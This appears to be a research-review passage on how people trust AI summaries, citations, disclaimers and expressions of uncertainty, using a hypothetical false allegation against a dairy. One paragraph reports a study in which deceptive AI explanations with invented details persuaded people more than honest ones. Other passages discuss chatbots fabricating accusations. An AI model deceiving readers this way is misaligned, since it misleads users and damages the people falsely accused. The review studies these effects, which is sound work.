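Wang and colleagues then checked whether the source each person ranked higher was the one that had changed their rating more. For attitudes, it was in 66.2% of cases. In 28.3%, the person ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had changed their rating more, a mistake the researchers call unrecognized reliance. The opposite mistake occurred in only 5.5% of cases. The figures for purchase intentions were almost identical.

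The ranking and the shift may measure different things, which would make the result less worrying. Suppose a woman reads the negative summary of the camera and drops from 4 to 2, then reads four angry reviews and stays at 2. This measure would attribute the whole drop to the summary. But she might reasonably rank the reviews as more helpful, because they convinced her that the summary was right. If they had been positive, she might have gone back up to 4. The analysis would still count her as unaware of what had influenced her.

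The arithmetic also has problems. The three percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for ties, even though many people did not respond to either source. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they counted those people. They also report that the summary had the larger influence in 27 to 28% of cases, about the same as the share in which it did so unnoticed. That would mean almost no one recognized when the summary had influenced them more. Yet participants ranked it above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, and they were usually right according to the paper's own figures. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

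Preferring human accounts still does little to protect people from being influenced by a summary they read first. The evidence that people can't tell what has influenced them is weaker, because those who ranked a source higher had also tended to shift their opinions further towards it, though the correlation was modest for both the summary and the reviews. If people do rely on AI summaries without realizing it, that would be a problem for warnings about AI, as Wang and colleagues note. Warnings are meant to make people sceptical, and these participants already were.

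### Summaries that depart from their sources

Wang and colleagues reversed their summaries by hand, but language models sometimes change the tone of a text without being instructed to. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that about 26% of the summaries they tested had a different sentiment from the original. They then had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They chose extreme examples for this test, such as a negative review with a positive summary. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The university describes this as "32% more likely to buy", but the gap is 32 percentage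 points, a relative increase of about 60%.

The result doesn't show whether people trust AI, although Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* contrasted it with surveys in which Americans say they don't. People who read a cheerful text wanted the product more than people who read a gloomier one, as they presumably would have if a person had written both. In the earlier formula, this is an effect of the text. It is large because the researchers chose the cases in which the text had changed most. The 26% rate is a poor guide to current systems, since the models included GPT-3.5 and several small open ones.

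Alessa told Live Science that when AI is used for higher-stakes tasks, such as summarizing students' profiles for school admissions, a shift in framing can affect how readers see a person.

A much larger experiment tested slanted summaries on search pages. In April 2025, 2,004 US adults each looked at a mock page of results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed, in random order, four results about benefits, four about harms and four that took no side. Four in five participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to stress only the benefits or only the harms and to base the summary on the page's results, so it gave readers no new facts. The averages below are on six-point scales, where higher means a more favourable attitude or a stronger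 intention to consume the product.

| Summary on the page | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, at the top | 3.89 | 3.65 |
| Benefits, in the middle | 3.74 | 3.53 |
| None | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Harms, in the middle | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Harms, at the top | 2.92 | 3.01 |

Participants' attitudes, intentions and support for related policies all moved towards the summary's side of the argument. Moving the summary to the top of the page had a significant further effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. Summaries about benefits and summaries about harms each changed attitudes by 0.38 points. The harm summaries lowered average intentions by 0.35 points, while the benefit summaries raised them by 0.14. Participants found the harm summaries more useful.

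Familiarity with the topic protected readers somewhat against the benefit summaries and less against the harm summaries. This matters for Tarnwick because the claim is about harm, and hardly anyone has prior knowledge of a small dairy's delivery trucks. People with more general trust in AI were easier to persuade. Placing a summary at the top moved readers' attitudes further but did not make them trust it more. So reliance and reported trust differed here, as they did in Wang and colleagues' shopping task.

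The experiment was not a fair comparison between AI and people, though. The search results had invented addresses, such as factcenter.com, so that participants would not favour outlets they knew. This was reasonable, but it also removed the *Courier*'s main advantage, its name. No group saw a slanted summary written by a human editor, and a 100-word box in the middle of twelve competing headlines would probably attract attention whoever wrote it.

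A summary of a comment thread also gives readers an impression of what other people think. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI summary on 144 people who read simulated discussions of political topics. One kind gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and it pushed readers towards the majority view more than the comments alone did. The other described the discussion in prose. It made polarized threads look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less.

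The two formats had nearly opposite effects, so it makes little sense to ask how far people trust AI summaries of forums in general. Readers who saw percentages may have been following the other commenters, whom the AI had only counted, rather than deferring to the AI. (GPT-4.5 had in fact written the comments, in the style of Reddit.) Suppose that 30 truckers call the claim about Tarnwick nonsense and two support it. The summary "Drivers disagree about whether Tarnwick alters its records" would help the accusers, while "94% of drivers reject the claim" would help the company, perhaps by more than the drivers' knowledge justifies, since most of them may never have worked there.

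A summary may also affect what people write. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on simulated social media. AI summaries raised the quality of users' comments but reduced engagement with the threads. The comments also became more similar in meaning to the summary. If that happened on the truckers' forum, people's new posts could repeat the summary's allegation, and the next reader might mistake them for independent accounts.

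### The missing experiment

None of these experiments involved an accusation. No published study appears to have shown readers an AI summary and a human account of the same allegation against a named person or organization and measured which they believed. Krueger and Osler discuss such claims at length, including an imagined chatbot that wrongly reports an affair between two film stars making a movie together. But they make a philosophical argument about what chatbots do, and did not test whether anyone believes the story.

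In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), about 1,200 people rated news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise their answers. One headline was about Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organization, and an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI explanation called the headline true and added details of a bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Deceptive verdicts with explanations like this were more persuasive than honest ones. A few specific details can evidently make a false claim about an organization more convincing, and language models supply such details easily. But the participants had no human fact-checker's explanation to compare, and details invented by a person might have been just as convincing.

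The direct experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give each group one of four texts: the *Courier* report, the forum post, an AI summary that credits Paul Reyes, or an AI summary that leaves him out. Some of the allegations would need to be true and some false. The researchers could measure whether readers believed the allegations and whether they checked them, and ask whether they would still buy the milk.

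Until somebody does this, studies of product reviews and policy questions are the best guide available, and some of their findings should carry over. Coming first was an advantage with both cameras and raw milk, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend much on the subject. Negative summaries had more influence in the shopping task, and this is likely to apply to accusations too, since they are negative by definition.

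The reviews' ability to correct a summary is less likely to carry over to the Tarnwick case. Four shoppers who love a camera have no obvious reason to lie about it. Readers would expect Tarnwick to deny altering its records whether or not it was guilty, so they may give its denial little weight. A bad camera also leaves many unhappy customers, so a reader can check the summary against general opinion, but the claim about Tarnwick may come from a single dismissed dispatcher. Finally, a summary of hundreds of reviews contains information that no single review does, whereas a summary of what Reyes said contains less than the newspaper report did.

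A reader loses nothing by believing a false claim about Tarnwick, so she has less reason to be careful than someone buying a camera. But people may be more hesitant to condemn someone on thin evidence than to reject a dog leash. The existing experiments can't show which tendency is stronger.

### When the correction comes later

Shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment read the second source right after the first. A correction to an accusation may arrive days later, and psychologists have long studied whether corrections still work after a delay. They call it continued influence when people keep relying on information after learning it was false. None of the work below tested AI summaries.

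*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (2024) used mock social media posts about fictional politicians. Participants rated falsely accused candidates lower than candidates who had never been accused, even though the accusations had been corrected. The difference appeared immediately and remained after delays of up to two days. After a delay, participants also remembered the accusations better than the refutations.

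Ecker and Rodricks (2020), however, found in *Do False Allegations Persist?* that a retracted allegation did not continue to affect people's stated opinions of the accused. Four earlier experiments had also found no lingering effect, but their rating method might have hidden one, so Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three more in *Did he or didn’t he?*. They describe the evidence as mixed. There is a real chance that some retracted allegations continue to affect opinions, but it would be too strong to say that they all do.

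In all of these studies, the people who read the accusation also read the correction. Whitlock's editor can print a correction where the *Courier*'s readers may see it, but a chatbot's answer about Tarnwick goes to one person in a private conversation. If the developer fixes the error a week later, only people who ask after that get the corrected answer, and the first reader still thinks the dairy altered its records.

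## Whether citations and disclaimers change belief

A later correction won't reach the first reader, so anything that protects Tarnwick has to appear with the answer. Developers usually add citations, which may not support the sentences they follow, and general disclaimers that the system can make mistakes. In most experiments, citations have slightly increased readers' trust, while disclaimers have hardly changed it.

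### Relevant links and random ones

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested whether a citation raises trust even when it has nothing to do with the answer. In March 2024, they recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. They also randomly assigned each person who saw citations to get either relevant links or links taken from other participants' questions. Citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and participants could see the web address by holding the mouse over the number. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 to 10.

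The researchers added the relevant links after ChatGPT had answered, by running its answer through a Google search and attaching the top results. These pages covered the same subject as the answer but did not necessarily support it.

| Citations shown | Average trust (1 to 10) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Both groups with citations gave significantly higher ratings than the group without, but five citations did no better than one. The supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* separates the relevant links from the random ones with a regression. Leaving out the adjustments for age, education and so on, it reads:

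$$\text{trust} = \text{baseline} + 0.394\,C - 0.268\,R$$

Here C is 1 if the answer has any citations, and R is 1 if those citations are random. Relevant citations add 0.39 points to trust, and random ones add about 0.13 (0.394 − 0.268).

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. About 870 ratings came from people given random links. With groups of this size, the standard error of the gap is about 0.1, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.13. The only direct comparison they report is between answers whose random links someone had inspected and answers with no links. The answers with inspected links were rated 7.55 on average, slightly but not significantly lower than those with no links.

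The 0.39 is less certain than it looks too. Like Li and Aral's regression, the analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from some people being more trusting than others. With a ρ of 0.3, the effect of a relevant citation would still be significant. With a ρ of 0.5, the standard error would grow from 0.09 to 0.21 and the effect would fall just short. The basic result is still believable, because Li and Aral also found a small rise in trust from links, in a much larger sample.

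Participants chose whether to inspect a link, and did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose links they inspected, but the experiment can't show that checking caused this, because the researchers randomized the citations but not the checking. People may have looked because they already doubted the answer. The abstract describes a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which makes it sound as if checking lowered their trust.

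Ding and colleagues had this second explanation in mind. They borrowed the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means, in part, not monitoring them, and so predicted that checking would be a symptom of distrust. The supplement supports them, since people who had inspected a random link did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, participants who trusted the AI less also made more use of the evidence behind its verdicts (r = −0.29). This is another correlation, but one participant described distrust coming first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

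If distrust leads people to check sources, links mostly help readers who already doubt the claim. A reader who immediately believes the sentence about Tarnwick would be the least likely to open the *Courier* article and find the denial.

### A sign of rigour

A citation can raise trust even when nobody opens the link, probably because readers see the bracketed number before they see the source. Textbooks, newspapers and Wikipedia have taught them that people who give references have usually looked something up and expect somebody to check. So readers infer from the number alone that research took place and that the claim would hold up if checked. The content of the linked page can affect only those who open it, and by then they are already more inclined to believe the sentence.

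It is sensible to treat a human writer's citation as evidence of research, because references take work and a false one is embarrassing. If Ana Whitlock cited an unrelated document, her editor would want to know why. An AI system's citation is much weaker evidence, because the system can add a link in a moment, even after writing the answer, as happened in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

Readers seem to reason this way. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American users of AI tools. One of them, a 17-year-old, said that a link makes it seem "they actually went in and did research", though he also said that links from AI systems had led him to fake websites. The finding that one citation did as well as five fits this account, since a single citation is enough to suggest that research was done.

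Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the effect of visible citations alone. In June 2025, they showed 5,151 US adults, all at least monthly users of generative AI, a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, which participants could not open. Answers with source icons got the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79 out of 5, but no two versions differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

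The sign of rigour therefore has a real but small effect. It raised ratings by about 0.4 points on Ding and colleagues' ten-point scale and 0.1 points on Li and Aral's seven-point scale, and its effect was too small to detect in the largest of the three experiments. The effect may depend on the kind of question. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers with and without various kinds of explanation. Giving the source raised trust more than any other kind of explanation for factual or technical questions, but participants largely ignored it for subjective ones. A link would probably make the factual allegation that Tarnwick altered its records more believable, but it might do less for a claim that Tarnwick is a bad employer.

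A more useful comparison for Tarnwick would be between a link and a source named in the sentence. One version of Warren and colleagues' screenshots combined icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a remark that few sources gave the same instructions. People who saw this version were the most satisfied that they had enough information to judge the answer, but "plant experts" does not name a specific source. No experiment yet seems to have compared a bracketed number with an attribution such as "according to Paul Reyes, whom Tarnwick dismissed in March".

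### When links help readers catch mistakes

The best evidence in favour of citations comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included three links. Participants then gave their final answers.

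The last column below shows how often people agreed with Theta's right answers minus how often they agreed with its wrong ones. Someone who agreed with every right answer and no wrong ones would score 100.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
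| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The differences start below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links alone made people's trust better calibrated, since they agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

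Here too, links made answers seem more rigorous. When Theta was wrong, people rated its justification at 3.90 out of 7 with links and 2.81 without. They were also more confident in their own final answers when they saw links, though some of that confidence came from people who had found the right answer in them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible, and 29 said they had rejected its answer when it gave no sources.

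Links helped here, whereas Ding and colleagues found mainly that they raised trust. The results differ partly because the experiments measured different things, since Ding and colleagues never asked whether an answer was right. Kim and colleagues' participants also had to find the correct answer, and the links could give it to them. Even when the researchers had prompted an AI search engine to defend a wrong answer, the pages it linked to were real and mostly accurate. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta because the sources contradicted it. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, so a minority probably produced most of the improvement.

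Whether a link helps Tarnwick therefore depends on how many readers open it and what they find. Suppose a share c of readers open the link and their belief in the allegation falls by d points, while everyone else sees the link and believes the allegation g points more. Average belief falls only if

$$c\,d > (1-c)\,g \quad\text{or}\quad g < \frac{c\,d}{1-c}$$

Suppose that reading the denial lowers belief by 40 points, an invented figure. If 10% of readers check the link, about the rate in Ding and colleagues' experiment, the link harms Tarnwick if it raises belief among the other readers by more than 4.4 points. If 28% check, as they did when Kim and colleagues gave links without an explanation, the threshold is 15.6 points. If the linked page only repeats the allegation, reading it leaves belief unchanged or raises it, so the link can't help the dairy.

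AI summaries also usually give supporting details along with their links. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers when Theta gave both, barely less than the 78.2% they accepted when it gave only a yes or no. The links seem to have roughly offset the harm from a fluent explanation.

Citations may work better when readers can see the evidence beside the claim, without leaving the page. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot whose citations opened a small window with the steps and results behind each claim. Participants who had this window rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect ones as less accurate, than participants who saw no explanation. They also identified incorrect claims better with the window than with the underlying computer code, presumably because the window was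 easier to read.

The results are less encouraging for summaries. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI answers to verify against a PDF document. Some also got an AI-written explanation, and others got a tool called TopK, a search-engine term for a list of the best-matching passages. The AI explanation made people trust and accept the answers more, while TopK made them accept fewer. For answers that combined several pieces of information, such as lists and summaries, both groups judged slightly less accurately than people who had only the document. TopK users tended to reject too many answers.

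A data analyst can settle a claim by looking at the data, but Tarnwick's truck records are not on the web. A citation can at most show readers that Reyes made the allegation and the company denied it.

### Notices that cover every answer

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is easier to add than a citation and needs no source. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar notice in Germany in October 2023. They asked 508 adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same conversation with a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Some participants, chosen at random, were also told that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality.

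The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found ChatAI or how credible they found its information. People rated the chatbot as slightly less objective when the notice was shown. This difference was statistically significant but below the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. Their later remark that the notice did not affect perceptions "at all" is therefore a little too strong.

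They reported effect sizes as Cohen's f, which converts into a share of the variation in ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis:

$$\text{share of variation} = \frac{f^2}{1+f^2}$$

The notice explained about half of one percent of the variation in how trustworthy people found ChatAI (f = 0.07), while their existing attitude to chatbots explained about 23% (f = 0.55). People who liked chatbots more tended to trust ChatAI more, whatever was in the notice.

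Inattention doesn't seem to explain the results, which were much the same when the researchers excluded the 55% of participants who failed a question checking whether they had taken in what they were told about the data. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the notice may have been too general, or that the information may have fitted what people already believed and so given them no reason to think about its source.

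Everything ChatAI told people about sunscreen was correct, so the experiment can't show whether a disclaimer helps anyone tell true from false.

A second experiment, in February 2024, changed the speaker instead of adding a warning. Some of the 1,059 participants, also in Germany, read the sunscreen information as answers from ChatAI, and others read the same words attributed to "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt", a human scientist. On seven-point scales, the scientist scored 5.64 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. The information scored 5.38 for credibility when attributed to the scientist and 4.96 when attributed to the chatbot.

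Participants found the scientist more objective than the machine, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in trust. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on the machine heuristic. Participants also found both speakers more objective when the text appeared gradually, as if someone were typing, than when it appeared all at once. This resembles Anderl and colleagues' finding that conversation adds credibility, although here the effect did not depend on whether the speaker was a machine.

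The credibility gap of 0.42 points is about ten times the gap in trust that Li and Aral found between AI answers and ordinary search. Much of the credibility gap probably comes from the title "Professor" rather than from Schmidt being human. A dismissed dispatcher or an anonymous trucker would not have that advantage, so the result is better evidence about how AI compares with experts than about how it compares with people in general.

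*A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025) compared trust in ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia in a survey experiment in Norway. Respondents found Google more functional and reliable than ChatGPT but equally helpful, and found ChatGPT more helpful than Wikipedia. The three did not differ significantly in perceived ability, benevolence or integrity, the qualities researchers traditionally use to measure trust in people. Reminding some respondents of ChatGPT's own statement that its information may be incorrect had no measurable effect on trust. The paper's summary gives no sample size or margin of error, so the experiment may have missed a small effect, but the result agrees with the German one.

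Both warnings repeated something most people had already heard, but notices can work when they tell people something new. Greussing and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people found a news-reading robot less credible after the researchers made them doubt its accuracy. In another, readers judged scientific papers more critically after learning that the papers were preprints, which other scientists had not yet reviewed. Greussing and colleagues also cite evidence that specific warnings about misinformation work better than general ones.

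### Doubt about a particular statement

There is a simple reason to expect more from specific warnings. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is true after a reader sees some mark on it:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{mark})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{mark})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{mark}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{mark}\mid\text{false})}$$

A disclaimer printed under every answer appears equally often under true and false claims, so the last fraction is 1, and a reader who already knew that chatbots make mistakes has no reason to change her mind about Tarnwick. An uncertainty signal is a mark or phrase that shows how confident the system is in a particular statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system marks 60% of its false claims and 10% of its true ones as "unconfirmed". If a claim had an even chance of being true beforehand, that chance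 falls to 14% with the mark and rises to 69% without it.

That calculation assumes that the signal usually appears on the right claims and that readers understand it. Warren and colleagues tested a signal unrelated to the truth. They assigned high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers, using labels, percentages, speech bubbles or phrases. Answers with high confidence averaged 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy, and those with low confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The signal changed people's judgment about as much as the truth did, and high confidence made wrong answers more believable as well as right ones.

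People also interpreted confidence signals differently. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A reader who believed this would be less likely to check the sentence about Tarnwick if it were marked "85% confident", although the figure may only measure how likely it is that the *Courier* printed the allegation.

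Plain words of doubt have done better. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 Americans answer eight difficult medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a phrase expressing doubt. One group saw first-person phrases, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

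| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person phrases significantly changed agreement and accuracy compared with an AI that never expressed doubt. The AI system in the last row was wrong half the time, so that result is weak evidence of how today's systems would affect accuracy.

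An exploratory analysis split the results by whether the AI was right. Within the first-person group, the AI's expressions of doubt lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when its answer was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when its answer was wrong. The impersonal phrases changed accuracy more, lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% on right answers and raising it from 32.8% to 48.0% on wrong ones.

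This is closer to calibrated trust than to a general loss of trust, which is surprising because the phrases expressing doubt were assigned to right and wrong answers at random. The phrases probably prompted people to check elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. People who look up a right answer usually keep it, while those who look up a wrong one may discover the mistake, so more searching would lower trust mainly in the wrong answers.

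That makes the result harder to apply to Tarnwick. Reliable medical information is easy to find online, but a search for Tarnwick's temperature records would lead back to Reyes and the truckers' forum. A reader would find the denial, which is useful, but would not find out what is true.

The exact wording of a hedge matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports rates of 4% for answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", apparently meaning the share of people who relied on the answer. These figures are rough, since perhaps only 25 people judged each phrase (every rate is a multiple of four). Still, the 32-point gap between the last two phrases, which mean almost the same thing, suggests that developers can't guess how readers will take a hedge and have to test it.

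Highlighting doubtful passages has had more mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment that used logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimates of quantities in pictures. According to Warren and colleagues, highlighting made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but also more likely to reject right ones. In Li and Aral's study, highlighting also lowered trust.

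Expressions of doubt can also make people less willing to use a system again. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person doubt rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt. Impersonal doubt had no such effect, but it did less to reduce mistaken agreement overall. A company that chose its wording to keep customers coming back would be tempted to leave the doubt out.

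### What would protect someone falsely described

A hedge in front of the allegation would not be enough to protect Tarnwick. When the medical AI gave a wrong answer and expressed doubt about it in the first person, 48% of participants answered wrongly, compared with 35% of people who had no AI. Most readers have never heard anything bad about the dairy, so "I'm not sure, but Tarnwick seems to have altered its records" would give them the idea, and they would probably think worse of the company than if they had read nothing.

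Readers also need to know why a claim is doubtful. This allegation is uncertain because it rests on one former employee's account and the company disputes it. A useful warning would include those reasons, and the system would have to leave it off claims with better support, such as a food safety inspector's finding. A notice at the foot of the page can't do this, though it may help the developer in court.

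Most readers will not open a link, so the answer itself needs to include the facts that would change their minds. For example, it could say, "Paul Reyes, a dispatcher whom Tarnwick dismissed in March, told the *Eastport Courier* that managers had him alter temperature records. Tarnwick denies it." The link would then be for readers who want more. Without the denial in the text, even a glance at the source could mislead. One participant in the medical experiment judged an answer correct whenever a link's title agreed with it, and a headline about Reyes's accusation would seem to confirm an answer that stated the accusation as fact.

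Some indirect evidence suggests that including the denial would help. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, a few explanations for wrong answers happened to be inconsistent. For example, one put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. A denial is a different kind of conflict, and readers may discount it, but it at least shows them that the claim is disputed.

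Naming Reyes could also backfire for Tarnwick, because some readers might believe a dispatcher more readily than an unsourced sentence. But those readers would at least be judging the allegation by its source, which is relevant to whether it is true.

If the AI system made up the allegation or confused Tarnwick with another dairy, no wording will make the sentence acceptable. A citation can help only if the system checks, before it answers, that the linked page supports the claim, and drops the claim if it doesn't. The reader then never sees the allegation, so it doesn't matter whether she opens links.

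That check would not catch a mistake in the *Courier* itself. If Reyes lied and Whitlock believed him, an accurate citation would point to a false report. The link would still help Tarnwick somewhat, because it would show the company where the claim came from and whom to ask for a correction.

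## What people say in surveys and what they click on

Researchers gave the participants in these experiments an AI summary to read. In daily life, how much a false summary hurts Tarnwick also depends on how many people see such summaries, whether they believe them and whether they open the *Courier* article. Surveys and browsing records give some idea of all three, but those below cover news and searches in general rather than accusations.

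### How many people see AI summaries

Most Americans now see AI summaries regularly. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed just over 5,000 adults in August 2025 and again in August 2026. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports how often people saw the summaries in each year. Pew also asked those who had seen them about trust and usefulness. Pew's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports the 2025 answers, and the newsletter Plainspoke (2026) reported the 2026 answers.

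| | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **All US adults** | | |
| See AI summaries often or extremely often | 45% | 59% |
| See them at least sometimes | 65% | 77% |
| Not sure how often they see them | 13% | 9% |
| **Adults who have seen them** | | |
| Have at least some trust in the information | 53% | 58% |
| Find it extremely or very useful | 20% | 25% |
| Find it somewhat useful | 52% | 51% |
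| Find it not too useful or not at all useful | 28% | 24% |

Eddy points out that the rise in the first row could mean that search engines show more summaries, that people notice them more, or both. In 2026, 76% of adults under 30 saw summaries often, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and over.

Trust rose by only five points among people who had seen the summaries, but that group also grew. If Pew asked everyone who had seen summaries at least rarely, the share of all US adults who had seen them and had some trust in them rose from about 39% in 2025 to about 48% in 2026. Most of this trust is mild. In 2025, only 6% of those who had seen the summaries trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust in them. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers (54% and 53% had at least some trust). Readers who would dismiss the *Courier* because of its politics might therefore accept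 the same allegation from a summary, though Pew did not test this.

People don't always report accurately what they have seen. In the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, 29% of French respondents said they had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week, although as far as the institute knew, Google had not yet launched AI Overviews there. Some of these people may have used another search engine, and others may have mistaken an ordinary text box for AI. Across the six countries surveyed, 19% of respondents didn't know whether they had seen an AI answer. Readers may therefore overlook an "AI" label quite often.

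Browsing records avoid this problem. Pew analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to install a tracking app (Lieb, 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*). In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary.

Someone who searched for Tarnwick on the day the *Courier* published its report might not have seen an AI summary. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), Google still leaves AI Overviews off most searches for hard news. They do appear for background questions related to the news, so a summary of the allegation is more likely to reach people who look up the dairy months later, when few will remember the original story or the denial.

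Some of those people may be searching to check what they have read. Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, reports that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to find out whether it is true. Suppose a reader doubts the *Courier* report and searches for Tarnwick. If she finds the summary "Tarnwick Dairy altered the temperature records of its delivery trucks", she may take it as independent confirmation, although it only repeats the *Courier*.

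### Why users and the general public give different answers

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people in the UK, France, Denmark, Norway, Finland, the United States, Japan, Australia and Argentina. Simon (2026), who co-wrote the report, summarized the findings in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. Of those who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, compared with 76% of those who had used it for advice and 72% of those who had used it for news.

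The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, which covers nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, gives a very different impression. According to its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. In the UK, only 6% trust AI answers, while 30% trust the news, according to Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026).

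The 75% and the 20% can both be right, because the first describes users and the second describes everybody. Imagine 100 adults in Eastport. Twenty of them asked a chatbot a factual question last week, and 15 of those 20 trust its answers. Of the 80 who didn't ask, five trust chatbots. So 75% of users trust chatbots, but only 20 of the 100 adults do. In general, if u is the share of people who use chatbots,

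$$\text{trust overall} = u \times \text{trust among users} + (1-u) \times \text{trust among everyone else}$$

The Digital News Report's figures fit this pattern. About 10% of its respondents use chatbots for news each week. Among these users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users, which works out to about 19.7% of all respondents (0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17).

Users are also not a random sample of the public. People who expect a chatbot to make things up are less likely to try one, and those who catch it doing so may stop using it and drop out of the 75%. High trust among users is therefore weak evidence that using AI makes people trust it, but it does show how the people most likely to ask a chatbot about Tarnwick feel about AI.

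Even among people who had used AI for news, 72% trusted it in the nine-country survey, compared with 44% in the Digital News Report. The choice of countries can't easily explain the gap. The Digital News Report includes Nigeria, Kenya and India, where trust in chatbots is relatively high, so it should have found more trust. The more likely reason is that the nine-country survey asked people about answers they had received themselves, whereas the Digital News Report asked about news from chatbots in general. Similarly, the Reuters Institute found that trust in the most widely used news brands was holding up better than trust in "the news".

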